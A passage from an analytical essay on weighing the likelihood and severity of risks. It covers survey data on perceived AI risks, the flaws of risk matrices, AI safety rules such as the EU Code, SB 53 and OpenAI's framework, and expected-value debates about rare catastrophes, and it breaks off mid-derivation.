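The explanations suggest different remedies. If experts adjust their estimates because one kind of error is worse than the other, researchers can tell them that only accuracy matters, or reward accurate forecasts. Those steps would do less if the cause is worry, or if severe scenarios are easier to imagine. If the cause is ambiguous language, numbers should help more than words such as "unlikely". But numbers don't help if people have to translate them back into a feeling of certainty. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, Windschitl and Weber gave people experts' numerical forecasts, and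 the context still affected how certain people felt on scales without numbers.

### AI outcomes rated on both scales

Several surveys have asked people to rate AI outcomes for both likelihood and badness. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, compared 119 academic AI experts, mostly in Germany, with 1,100 members of the German public. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years. The six-point scales covered likelihood, personal risk, usefulness, and how positive or negative the development would be if it came true (its "value"). These are some of the average ratings, converted to a scale from −100 to +100:

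| Statement | Experts: likelihood | Experts: risk | Experts: value | Public: likelihood | Public: risk | Public: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 91 | 78 | −92 | 68 | 68 | −66 |
| AI determines warfare | 40 | 72 | −45 | 24 | 66 | −51 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 | 44 | −51 | 18 | 57 | −46 |
| AI destroys humanity | −76 | 31 | −81 | −20 | 42 | −43 |
| AI drives cars | 60 | −11 | 50 | 69 | 36 | 4 |

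Across all 71 statements, the correlation between likelihood and risk was only 0.04 for experts and 0.15 for the public, and neither was statistically significant. Experts thought positive developments were somewhat more likely than negative ones, with a correlation of 0.27 between likelihood and value. For the public, that correlation was 0.05.

Brauner and colleagues also compared people instead of statements. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI in general also tended to think its developments were more likely, with a correlation of 0.21. The correlation could arise because worry raises likelihood estimates, because people who expect AI to become more powerful see more danger in it, or because some people choose high numbers on every scale. For experts, the correlation was 0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance in a group of 119.

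The weak correlations across statements don't rule out an effect of severity on judged likelihood. If the worst outcomes really are less likely, accurate judgement would produce a negative correlation, and a tendency to see bad outcomes as likelier could cancel it. The statements also include both dangers and benefits, so they aren't a good test of how people compare one danger with another.

The averages for individual statements are harder to explain. Both groups rated criminal misuse as riskier and more negative than the destruction of humanity. Low likelihood can explain some of the difference in risk, because someone who is sure that AI won't destroy humanity may reasonably see little personal risk from it. But it shouldn't explain the difference in value, because the value question told people to assume that the development came true. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so their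 difference in value could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the public's difference, which is twice as large and comes from more than 200 ratings per statement.

Three things could contribute to these ratings: people's insensitivity to scale, rating statements without comparing them directly, and different views about extinction itself. In Coleman and colleagues' American surveys, about a quarter of people thought human extinction within the next century would be neither good nor bad, and almost 7% thought it would be good. The ratings also don't fit a simple explanation based on dread, since the public rated criminal misuse as riskier than AI that humans can no longer control.

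People may partly be expressing a general attitude to each development when they rate its risks. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) analyses the public data separately. Ratings of risk to oneself and harm to society correlated so strongly (0.93) that the researchers dropped the question about society. Statements rated riskier also tended to be rated less useful (a correlation of −0.52), although a technology can be both dangerous and useful.

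Hoes and Gilardi found a similar pattern in their experiments on news headlines about AI. In the third experiment, 4,800 Americans rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms such as bias and job losses, but as having about the same impact if they occurred. Each person rated both kinds of harm and so could compare them. The scale may have left little room to rate extinction as much worse, because someone who gives mass unemployment 9 out of 10 can rate extinction only one point higher. The question was also worded "How significant would be the impact", which doesn't directly measure how bad people think the outcome would be.

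Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" an outcome. They came to suspect that the answers mixed likelihood with impact, so they then asked about each separately.

### Which question to ask first

None of these studies randomized whether people judged severity or likelihood first, and the order could plausibly push likelihood estimates up or down. Judging severity first could raise the estimate, either through worry or because underestimating the likelihood then seems like a worse mistake. But it could also lower the estimate by letting people express their alarm in the severity answer instead of the probability.

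Another experiment by Coleman and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that separating the two judgements lowers likelihood estimates. They spent 10 to 15 minutes training some of their 568 participants to estimate an event's probability and harm separately and then multiply them. The trained group's median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group. However, the training included an example of an unlikely volcanic eruption that was still worth preparing for, which may have made people more comfortable with small probabilities.

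Until someone tests question order directly, it is probably safer to ask for likelihood first, as a number and with a stated harm threshold. After respondents have seen the whole list of risks, researchers can ask how bad the harm would be if each event happened. The severity question then can't influence the likelihood answer, although a frightening description of the event still can.

The points exercise that Saeri and colleagues used avoids the choice of which question to ask first, but its levels of harm have labels such as "severe" and "catastrophic", which may affect how many points experts give them. Researchers could test this by showing some experts, chosen at random, the same definitions without the labels. For surveys with separate questions, they could ask half the experts about severity first and the other half about likelihood first. If the group that judged severity first gave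 a higher average probability, the difference would show how much the severity question had raised the likelihood estimates.

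## Combining likelihood and severity in matrices, laws and company rules

To decide which risks to deal with first, an organisation has to combine its judgements of how likely and how severe each one is. Many use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green for acceptable risks, yellow for those to monitor and red for those that require action. An assessor picks a band on each side and reads off the colour. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) reports that the World Health Organization uses matrices for public health emergencies, and that other institutions use them for terrorism, finance and road building.

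### When a matrix gets the order wrong

The best-known criticism is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which showed that a matrix can rank risks worse than chance when severe events are less frequent than mild ones. For example, suppose a matrix has four cells, divided at a likelihood of 50% and at 500 deaths. A risk is red if it is above both lines, green if it is below both, and yellow otherwise.

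| Risk | Likelihood | Deaths if it happens | Colour | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70% | 50 | Yellow | 35 |
| E | 40% | 350 | Green | 140 |
| F | 10% | 650 | Yellow | 65 |

E has the most expected deaths but the safest colour. These numbers follow Cox's pattern, in which likelihood falls steadily as severity rises. Here, severity rises by ten deaths for each percentage point that likelihood falls. Among risks that fit this pattern, every green risk has at least 125 expected deaths and every yellow risk has fewer, so the matrix gets every comparison between green and yellow wrong, while random guessing would get half of them right on average.

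Vatanpour and colleagues expect this kind of negative correlation in many, if not most, of the areas where people use matrices, because safety work has already made the most serious events rarer. The correlation is also plausible for AI, where small frauds are common and nobody has seen a catastrophe.

The researchers tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. Frequency and severity had a rank correlation of −0.81, so the conditions for Cox's problem existed, but every yellow infection still had a higher calculated risk than every green one. They found wrong rankings only after they added four invented infections, based on a curve fitted to the real data. Two of these were yellow with risk scores of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with a score of 3 was green.

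The test suggests that the worst case is less common than Cox's example might imply, although 12 infections are a small sample and none was in the two highest risk categories. It also helped that most bands covered a tenfold range, which suits frequencies that differ by a factor of a million. Equal-width bands, like those in the example with D, E and F, group very different risks together at the low end.

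Even when each band covers a tenfold range, two risks in the same cell can differ almost tenfold in likelihood and almost tenfold in severity, and so almost a hundredfold in expected harm. The green cells in the blood study held infections with scores from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold difference, and the matrix gave no basis for dealing with one before another.

### Scores that reverse the ranking

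Many organisations also number the bands and calculate a score for each risk. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined this practice in 30 papers from the oil and gas industry. According to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), they found that 25 papers gave higher numbers to more likely or more serious events and five did the opposite. The choice of direction can change which risk ranks first.

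A company might number each side of its risk matrix from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. If 5 is the highest band, risk G might score 5 for likelihood and 1 for severity, while risk H scores 3 and 2. H then ranks first, by 6 to 5. If the company numbers the same bands in the other direction, G scores 1 × 5 = 5 and H scores 3 × 4 = 12. The lowest product now marks the greatest risk, so G ranks first, although neither risk has changed.

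Thomas and colleagues also varied the width of the bands and found that a small change could greatly alter the ranking. There is no accepted way to choose the widths, and many people use the ones in their company's guidance. The top band is a particular problem because it has no upper limit. In one typical matrix, every loss above $20 million is "catastrophic", so an accident that costs just over $20 million gets the same score as one that costs $50 billion, about as much as the Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost BP.

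Inconsistent colouring is easier to fix. In most of the papers, some red cells represented less risk than some yellow ones. A company can correct the colours, but it still has to decide where to divide the bands.

### Equal steps in the Delphi study's scale

An average on a scale from 1 to 5 has the same weakness, because it treats each step as equal. MIT FutureTech gave the experts in the Delphi study these definitions for financial loss and deaths, among others:

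| Level | Financial loss | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Up to $10,000 | None |
| 2. Minor | $10,000 to $1 million | None |
| 3. Substantial | $1 million to $100 million | 1 to 99 |
| 4. Severe | $100 million to $10 billion | Up to 1 million |
| 5. Catastrophic | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Over 1 million |

The minimum financial loss for each level rises a hundredfold from level 2 to level 3, a hundredfold again from level 3 to level 4, and a thousandfold from level 4 to level 5. The minimum number of deaths rises ten thousandfold from level 4 to level 5. A loss of $50 billion falls between levels, so an expert who expected a loss of that size had to round it up or down.

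A risk that is certain to cause severe harm (level 4) has an average severity of 4, while a risk with an even chance of causing minor (level 2) or catastrophic (level 5) harm averages 3.5. The first risk ranks higher, but if each harm costs the least its level allows, its expected loss is $100 million and the second's is $50 billion. Numbering the top level 7 instead of 5 would keep the levels in the same order but raise the second risk's average to 4.5, putting it first.

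The study's own results show a milder form of this problem. The averages for dangerous capabilities and false information differ by less than 2%, but their chances of catastrophe, 21.5% and 12.8%, differ by a factor of about 1.7. At the lowest loss in each band, those chances contribute $21.5 billion and $12.8 billion to the expected loss, while severe harm would add only $100 million to either figure even if it were certain. The chance of catastrophe therefore matters most for expected losses. The true ratio could be smaller, but the averages would hide even a large and certain difference.

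In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) lists this kind of arithmetic among 24 problems with matrices and recommends using real quantities instead. The Delphi study makes that partly possible because it collected probabilities for each level. But quantifying a harm such as the loss of democracy would require someone to assign it a price or a number of deaths, and giving a range of estimates may be more honest than giving one figure.

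### Matrices for discussion and screening

People who defend matrices usually argue that they are useful, not that they rank risks accurately. The risk practitioner Julian Talbot (2018) accepts Cox's list of faults, but finds matrices very effective for getting quick results in a workshop and for presenting data. When members of a group disagree about which cell a risk belongs in, they at least learn that they have different events or different probabilities in mind. Vatanpour and colleagues also advise against abandoning matrices, and say the results should "inform, but not drive" decisions.

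Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when engineers told Bratvold that matrices were good communication tools, he replied that with a matrix "we are having the wrong conversation". Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel had looked for published evidence that matrices improve decisions and found none. The defence therefore rests on experience, which gives some support for using a matrix to start a discussion, but not for using its colours to decide how to spend money.

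Screening needs less precision than ranking because it only has to separate the risks that need closer study from those that don't. It can still fail if it selects too many risks. Saeri and colleagues write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would probably trigger mandatory safeguards. In their study, 18 AI risks reached that level. A matrix that put them all in a red cell would show a government that they are serious, but wouldn't help it choose among them.

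### Britain's reasonable worst-case scenarios

To place a risk on a matrix, an assessor needs one likelihood and one severity, even though the risk could cause a range of harms with different likelihoods. In its National Risk Register, the British government handles this by choosing a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, the worst version that is still plausible after officials discard highly unlikely variations. Officials then estimate the likelihood and impact of that scenario and plot it on a matrix.

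This is useful for emergency planning, because a hospital that can cope with a very bad winter can usually cope with a moderately bad one. It works less well for ranking, because choosing a more extreme scenario raises a risk's severity and lowers its likelihood. The risk's position therefore depends on where officials draw the line between plausible and highly unlikely. If one department chooses a scenario with a 1 in 20 chance and another chooses one with a 1 in 500 chance, the positions in the matrix reflect the departments' judgements about what is reasonable as well as the risks themselves.

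The choice of scenario mattered before COVID-19. The register's 2017 edition had separate entries for pandemic influenza, with up to 750,000 deaths, and new infectious diseases, with up to 100. COVID-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised the method in its first report, in July 2024. It found that the government had relied too much on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic, and had planned more for coping with the effects of a disease than for preventing its spread. It recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios for each risk. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the government's method, also recommended using several scenarios. For AI-assisted fraud, for instance, one scenario could cover ordinary losses and another the failure of a major bank. The register's 2023 edition listed AI in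 general as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge, and left it off the matrix, so no scenario had to be chosen for it.

### AI rules that start with severity

Several rules for AI companies use severity differently. They first select risks that could do very great harm, usually of certain named kinds, and companies then consider how likely that harm is and which safeguards they need. Three important examples are the European Union's code for advanced AI models, California's SB 53, and the framework that OpenAI wrote for its own models. They select different risks:

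| Risk | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | For research only |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | If AI acts without meaningful human oversight | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | AI self-improvement, with other parts for research only |
| Mass manipulation | Yes | No | No |
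| Discrimination, unemployment, concentration of power | Not named, but possible | No | No |

Two of the Delphi study's top five risks by severity, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", largely match categories in all three sets of rules. None of the three has a separate category for competitive dynamics. A company can't find a race between companies by testing a model, because racing isn't something a model does.

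### The EU's definition and its code

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but gives no formula for combining them. The definition excludes almost nothing, since a small chance of a trivial harm is still a risk. The Act's definition of "systemic risk" is much narrower. It covers risks that are specific to the most advanced general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely.

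*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can meet the Act's duties for these risks. The Code is voluntary, according to its chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for others, such as risks to fundamental rights. The Code therefore covers some harms that cause no deaths, but companies have considerable freedom to decide whether a risk outside the four qualifies.

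Biased decisions by a simple hiring program fall outside the Code, however many people they affect, because they don't come from an advanced general-purpose model. (The Act has separate rules for particular uses of AI, including hiring.)

Likelihood matters more at the next stage. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must estimate how likely and how severe each selected risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and reduce it if it isn't. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the Act requires such measures to take account of both likelihood and severity. The Code allows companies to present their estimates as a risk matrix, so the problems Cox described can recur at this stage.

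### California's threshold

SB 53 applies its threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, to a single incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", but the law gives no minimum probability. Risk A in the first section's example, with a 90% chance of 100 deaths, would be large enough. Risk C, with a 0.01% chance of ten million deaths, would also be large enough, but it would qualify only if a court or regulator considered so small a chance material.

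However large the harm, an incident counts only if the model also gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. This covers an AI agent that shuts down a power grid by itself, but apparently not a similar attack by criminals who use AI to write the malware and direct every step themselves.

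The law also leaves out political manipulation, job losses and concentration of power, even if they affect millions of people. The damage they do usually doesn't come from a single incident, and they don't involve the kinds of conduct the law lists.

### OpenAI's five criteria

Risk A would not reach OpenAI's much higher threshold of "severe harm", which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an AI capability if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

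- OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- The harm could reach the level of severe harm.
- The outcome was not possible with the tools available in 2021, at the same scale or cost or by the same kind of attacker.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody could feasibly repair it.

The three areas that met the criteria were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. None of the criteria sets a minimum likelihood. The first requires only a plausible path, and OpenAI assesses the likelihood of severe harm when it evaluates a particular model's safeguards.

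The other criteria exclude risks for reasons unrelated to likelihood or severity. Ordinary fraud fails the fourth, although fraud on a scale that was impossible in 2021 might pass. A gradual rise in unemployment would probably fail the fifth. The second is part of the reason OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research, because it can't fully study their development without access to classified information.

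OpenAI also removed persuasion from the first version's list of risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its criteria, that many of the problems needed solutions across society, and that it would handle them through other policies. An election won through AI propaganda could change a country for decades without killing thousands of people or causing measurable economic damage, so a threshold based only on deaths, injuries and money can miss it.

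The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. This is a serious weakness if people tend to overlook what they can't easily picture. A company can't describe the path to a failure that nobody has thought of, or build a test for it. This restriction does have a practical advantage, because a company's engineers can act on a test result more easily than on a vague fear.

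Being on the list has consequences. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the framework's highest level for cybersecurity, and it was also responding to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes. OpenAI said then that it would revise the framework, but still used it in September, when *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level.

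OpenAI has a second, longer list of risks for legal purposes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. The list includes harmful manipulation and loss of control, and the document uses the same threshold for harm as SB 53. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for every risk on the longer list except manipulation. It is still developing a method for manipulation, and thinks monitoring after a model's release may address that risk better than testing beforehand.

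## The expected-value case for giving priority to unlikely catastrophes

The usual defence of rules that start with severity, such as OpenAI's framework and SB 53, is an argument about expected harm. It has three premises:

- A harm matters in proportion to its probability, so a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths is as bad as ten certain deaths.
- The largest possible harms are many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) greater than common ones.
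- People can lower the probability of the largest harms at a cost that isn't also many orders of magnitude greater.

A small cut in a small probability can prevent more expected harm than a large cut in a common harm. For example, halving the deaths from a danger that kills 10,000 people every year would save 5,000 lives a year. Lowering the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people alive, from three in a million to two in a million, would save an expected 8,000 lives a year, although the reduction would almost certainly turn out to have made no difference.

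Under the expected-value argument, a low probability still lowers a risk's priority, but a severe enough outcome can make up for that.

### Posner's cost–benefit version

In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, the US judge Posner (2006) considered a tsunami as destructive as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. If one strikes every century and kills 250,000 people, it kills an average of 2,500 a year. Warning systems and public education would probably cost less than those losses, so they are worth having. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives but would usually cost too much, because the yearly cost has to be compared with the yearly expected loss rather than the full 250,000 deaths.

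Posner had already applied this reasoning to larger disasters in his 2004 book, *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) reviews his method, inverse cost–benefit analysis, which divides a government's yearly spending on preventing a disaster by what the disaster would cost. The result is the yearly probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability is much higher, the government is probably spending too little.

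NASA was spending about $4 million a year on mapping dangerous asteroids, out of a budget of more than $10 billion, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Panic & predictability*. Posner put the cost of an asteroid that causes extinction at $600 trillion. NASA's spending would equal the expected yearly loss if the yearly chance of such a strike were 1 in 150 million, which is close to scientists' estimates. For an asteroid two kilometres wide that kills 1.5 billion people, he put the cost at $3 quadrillion, so the same spending would equal the expected loss at a chance of 1 in 750 million. The estimated chance was 1 in 250,000, about 3,000 times higher. Posner concluded that governments should spend more, and Parson finds this persuasive.

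In these figures, the asteroid that kills everyone costs only a fifth as much as the one that kills a quarter of humanity. This is because Posner sharply reduced the value of a life when the chance of death was below one in a million, a step Parson rejects. Parson also objects that the method compares total spending with total loss. If nobody could deflect a large asteroid, the right amount to spend on deflection would be zero, however large the loss.

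This version of the argument requires a monetary value for a human life and a usable estimate of the catastrophe's probability. It doesn't depend on counting future generations, although Posner doubled the number of deaths from extinction to partly account for them.

### Counting only people alive today

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or who will exist whatever we decide. Extinction is then bad for the people it kills, but the lives that never begin are not a further loss.

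*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* roughly estimates the value of reducing extinction risk for people alive today. The world had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5 years. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. A 1% risk of extinction over a century, spread evenly, is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year. Removing one year's risk would save 24.7 million years of life in expectation, equivalent to about 760,000 deaths at the average age. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so extinction can rank alongside the world's major causes of death even when only people alive today are counted.

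The result depends heavily on the 1% figure. If the risk were one in a million per century, eliminating it for one year would save the equivalent of 76 lives, and many ordinary health programmes would do more good.

### Counting future generations

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) also counts the value of all the people who could live later if humanity survives. As an example, Matheny estimates the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction by asteroid. Newberry later built on that work in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth objects*.

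A simplified calculation of this kind shows how much the extra premise adds. According to Parson, an asteroid ten kilometres wide, large enough to kill most or all people, strikes every 50 to 100 million years. The chance of such a strike in a given century is therefore between one and two in a million. Suppose a $20 billion programme could remove a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

| Lives counted | Lives lost in extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
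|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 8,000 | $2.5 million |
| Twice that number, following Posner | 16 billion | 16,000 | $1.25 million |
| A low estimate of all future lives | 10 million billion | 10 billion | $2 |

The probability and the programme's price are the same in every row. If only people alive today are counted, the programme costs about as much per life saved as rich countries are willing to pay, which Parson puts at a few million dollars. If future people are counted too, it would be one of the most cost-effective programmes available.

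The low estimate in the last row comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time, about 10^16 people could still live. Reducing the risk of extinction by "one millionth of one percentage point" would then save 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom's much larger estimate, 10^52 lives, assumes that future minds will mostly run on computers. He argues that even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, a tiny reduction in risk would be worth more than saving a billion lives today.

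Bostrom's version needs stronger moral premises than Posner's. It assumes that the value of lives adds up without limit, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. It also assumes that a life is worth the same whenever it is lived, and whether or not the person would exist anyway. Bostrom presents these as simplifying assumptions. Someone can accept the first premise of the expected-harm argument, that harms matter in proportion to their probability, and still reject any of these assumptions.

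Bostrom's resulting rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He defines existential catastrophe as extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a lasting worldwide tyranny could count even if it killed nobody. Under this definition, whether humanity can recover matters more than how many people die. A lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) similarly distinguishes recessions and wars, after which people can rebuild, from events that could end humanity.

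Even if future people count fully, ordinary life-saving may deserve some of the credit given to preventing extinction. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective* describes a challenge by Alexandrie and Eden, who point out that other programmes also affect how many people live later. A child saved from malaria may have children and grandchildren. If a population keeps growing in proportion to its size, saving 1% of it today makes every later generation 1% larger, which adds as many future people as cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The long-run gain from saving one child is much smaller if land or food limits the population, because the child's descendants then mostly take the place of other people.

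### Weitzman's fat tails

How much the rarest disasters add to expected harm depends on how quickly likelihood falls as severity rises. If a disaster ten times as large is always one-twentieth as likely, each tenfold increase in size adds half as much expected harm as the one before, and an analyst can ignore the largest disasters without much error. If the larger disaster is instead one-fifth as likely, each increase adds twice as much as the one before, and the total depends mostly on the largest disaster possible.

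A probability distribution has a fat tail if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that people should expect fat tails whenever they have little experience of extremes. A bell curve has a thin tail if people know its exact spread, but in practice they have to estimate the spread from limited data. Once they allow for the spread being wider than it looks, the combined distribution has a fat tail. More data makes that tail thinner but never removes it.

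Weitzman combined this with the idea that money matters more to people as they become poorer. In his model, the probability of a disaster falls as a power of its scale s, while the value of an extra dollar to the survivors grows exponentially with s. If the probability is proportional to 1/s^10 and the value to e^s, for example, their product is about 0.000002 at s = 10 and about 3 × 10^23 at s = 100, even though the probability is ten billion times smaller at the larger scale.

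This leads to what Weitzman calls the dismal theorem. As the limit on possible losses is lifted, the expected value of a little extra future consumption grows without bound. Cost–benefit analysis then gives no stable answer, because the result depends on where the analyst cuts off the worst cases.

To keep the amount a society would pay finite, Weitzman sets a floor below which consumption cannot fall, based on how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. If they value survival at 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of today's level, and an extra dollar there is worth 10,000 times as much as a dollar now. If they value it at 1,000 times yearly consumption, the floor is 0.1% and the extra dollar is worth a million times as much. A tenfold disagreement about the value of survival, which nobody can measure, therefore changes the value of an extra dollar in the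 worst case a hundredfold.

Weitzman's example was global warming, for which he used a 5% chance of eventually exceeding 10°C and a 1% chance of exceeding 20°C. He called these figures extremely crude.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepts that rare events can matter a great deal but argues that the theorem rests on very strong assumptions, including that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. If that were true, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Societies tolerate some tiny risks of disaster when preventing them would be ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus thinks the loss should be treated as enormous but finite.

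The tail also has to be fat enough. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the expected value becomes infinite only if people's risk aversion is greater than one plus a number k, which is higher when large losses are rarer. He estimated k from declines in national output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and from a second dataset on declines in consumption. The estimates ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5. With k at 3, risk aversion would have to be above 4, while Weitzman himself suggested 2 as a plausible value. However, a country in collapse can still receive food and aid from others. That help would not be available in a worldwide disaster, so its tail could be fatter than these estimates suggest.

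Nordhaus also disputed the climate figures. Weitzman had averaged the extreme estimates from 22 studies, which exaggerates the extremes if the studies contain independent information. Nordhaus used ice cores to put an upper limit of roughly 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. With a firm limit, the sum of expected harm must be finite.

His most useful objection for setting priorities is that the theorem doesn't include policies. The worst asteroids might account for most of the expected harm and still be irrelevant to a decision if no available measure could stop them. He suggests testing whether the tail matters by repeating an analysis with rarer and rarer events. For example, a building code might keep houses 100 metres from an earthquake fault to guard against a once-a-century earthquake. If the required distance hardly changes for a once-in-10,000-years earthquake,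 planners can stop the analysis there, but if it keeps rising to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, they need to consider even rarer earthquakes.

Nordhaus concluded that nobody had yet found a real case in which the theorem holds, though he listed "robotic enslavement" among the other dangers that deserve attention. For AI, the dispute neither refutes nor proves the second premise of the expected-harm argument. Having little experience of AI disasters is a reason to expect a fat tail, but it doesn't show how fat the tail is or which of the 24 risks in the Delphi study has the fattest.

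### Pascal's mugging and thresholds

If we always follow expected value, anyone who claims the stakes are high enough seems able to control our decisions. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to save a vast number of lives in return. You think the chance of this is one in a thousand trillion. The stranger then raises the offer to a billion trillion lives. The expected number of lives saved is now a million, so you should apparently hand over the wallet.

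A similar worry is that we can never rule out that an action will cause a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) answer in *Probing the Improbable* that dropping a pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, and not dropping it is just as likely to do so, so the two tiny chances cancel out. This answer works less well against Pascal's mugger, whose promise gives at least a very slight reason to think paying is better.

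In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), the philosopher Bradley Monton offers a more direct solution, which is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Otherwise, he argues, people can end up poor, or even close to death, by repeatedly making sacrifices for prizes they will almost certainly never receive. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon had already suggested ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day.

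Any probability threshold makes decisions depend on how people divide up events. Suppose a government ignores risks below one in a million, and engineered pandemics have a five-in-a-million chance of ending humanity. It would prepare for them as a single risk, but if it listed ten kinds of virus separately, each with a chance of one in two million, it would ignore them all. Posner's lower value for lives at small probabilities is a milder version of the same policy, and it gave extinction a lower cost than the death of 1.5 billion people.

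### Why every policy has a cost

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every policy for weighing tiny chances of enormous payoffs has some troubling implication. A series of trades illustrates their proof. You start with a guaranteed extra year of happy life. You can trade it for a 99% chance of ten years, then trade that for a slightly smaller chance of 100 years, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces your chance of winning by only 1% of its current value.

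Each trade looks attractive. But after 2,000 of them, your chance of living at all is about 1 in 540 million. There are only three ways to respond:

- Accept every trade, and give up a certain good for an almost hopeless chance of an enormous one. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.
- Refuse at some point, even though the next prize could be as large as you like and the extra risk is tiny. They call this timidity.
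- Say that each trade is an improvement but that the final gamble is worse than the starting point. This gives up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

Monton's threshold is a form of timidity because, when the probability of winning a prize is just above the threshold, no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight loss of probability.

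Hayden Wilkinson defends the first response in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). Fanaticism is the view that, for any guaranteed good outcome, a tiny chance of a sufficiently better one is preferable. Wilkinson gives a similar argument from small trades and also shows that people who reject fanaticism face a strange problem, because under some plausible assumptions their choices have to depend on things they can't affect. For example, if additional value counts for less when the world's total is already high, someone deciding between two charities might first need to know how good life was in ancient Egypt.

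These arguments make it harder to dismiss expected value just because it can lead to absurd gambles, since the alternatives also have absurd results. But they don't show that recklessness is the least bad of the three. A person can reasonably think it worse to lose everything on a one-in-540-million chance than to stop trading at an arbitrary point.

### Thorstad's argument about later centuries

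David Thorstad, another philosopher, accepts expected-value reasoning for the sake of argument but questions how large the future will be. If existential risk is high in every century, humanity probably won't last long, so preventing extinction now preserves a much smaller future than Bostrom's figures suggest.

In a simple model, each century has the same value v and the same chance r of ending in extinction. If humanity gets through the present century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

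v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r

Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv

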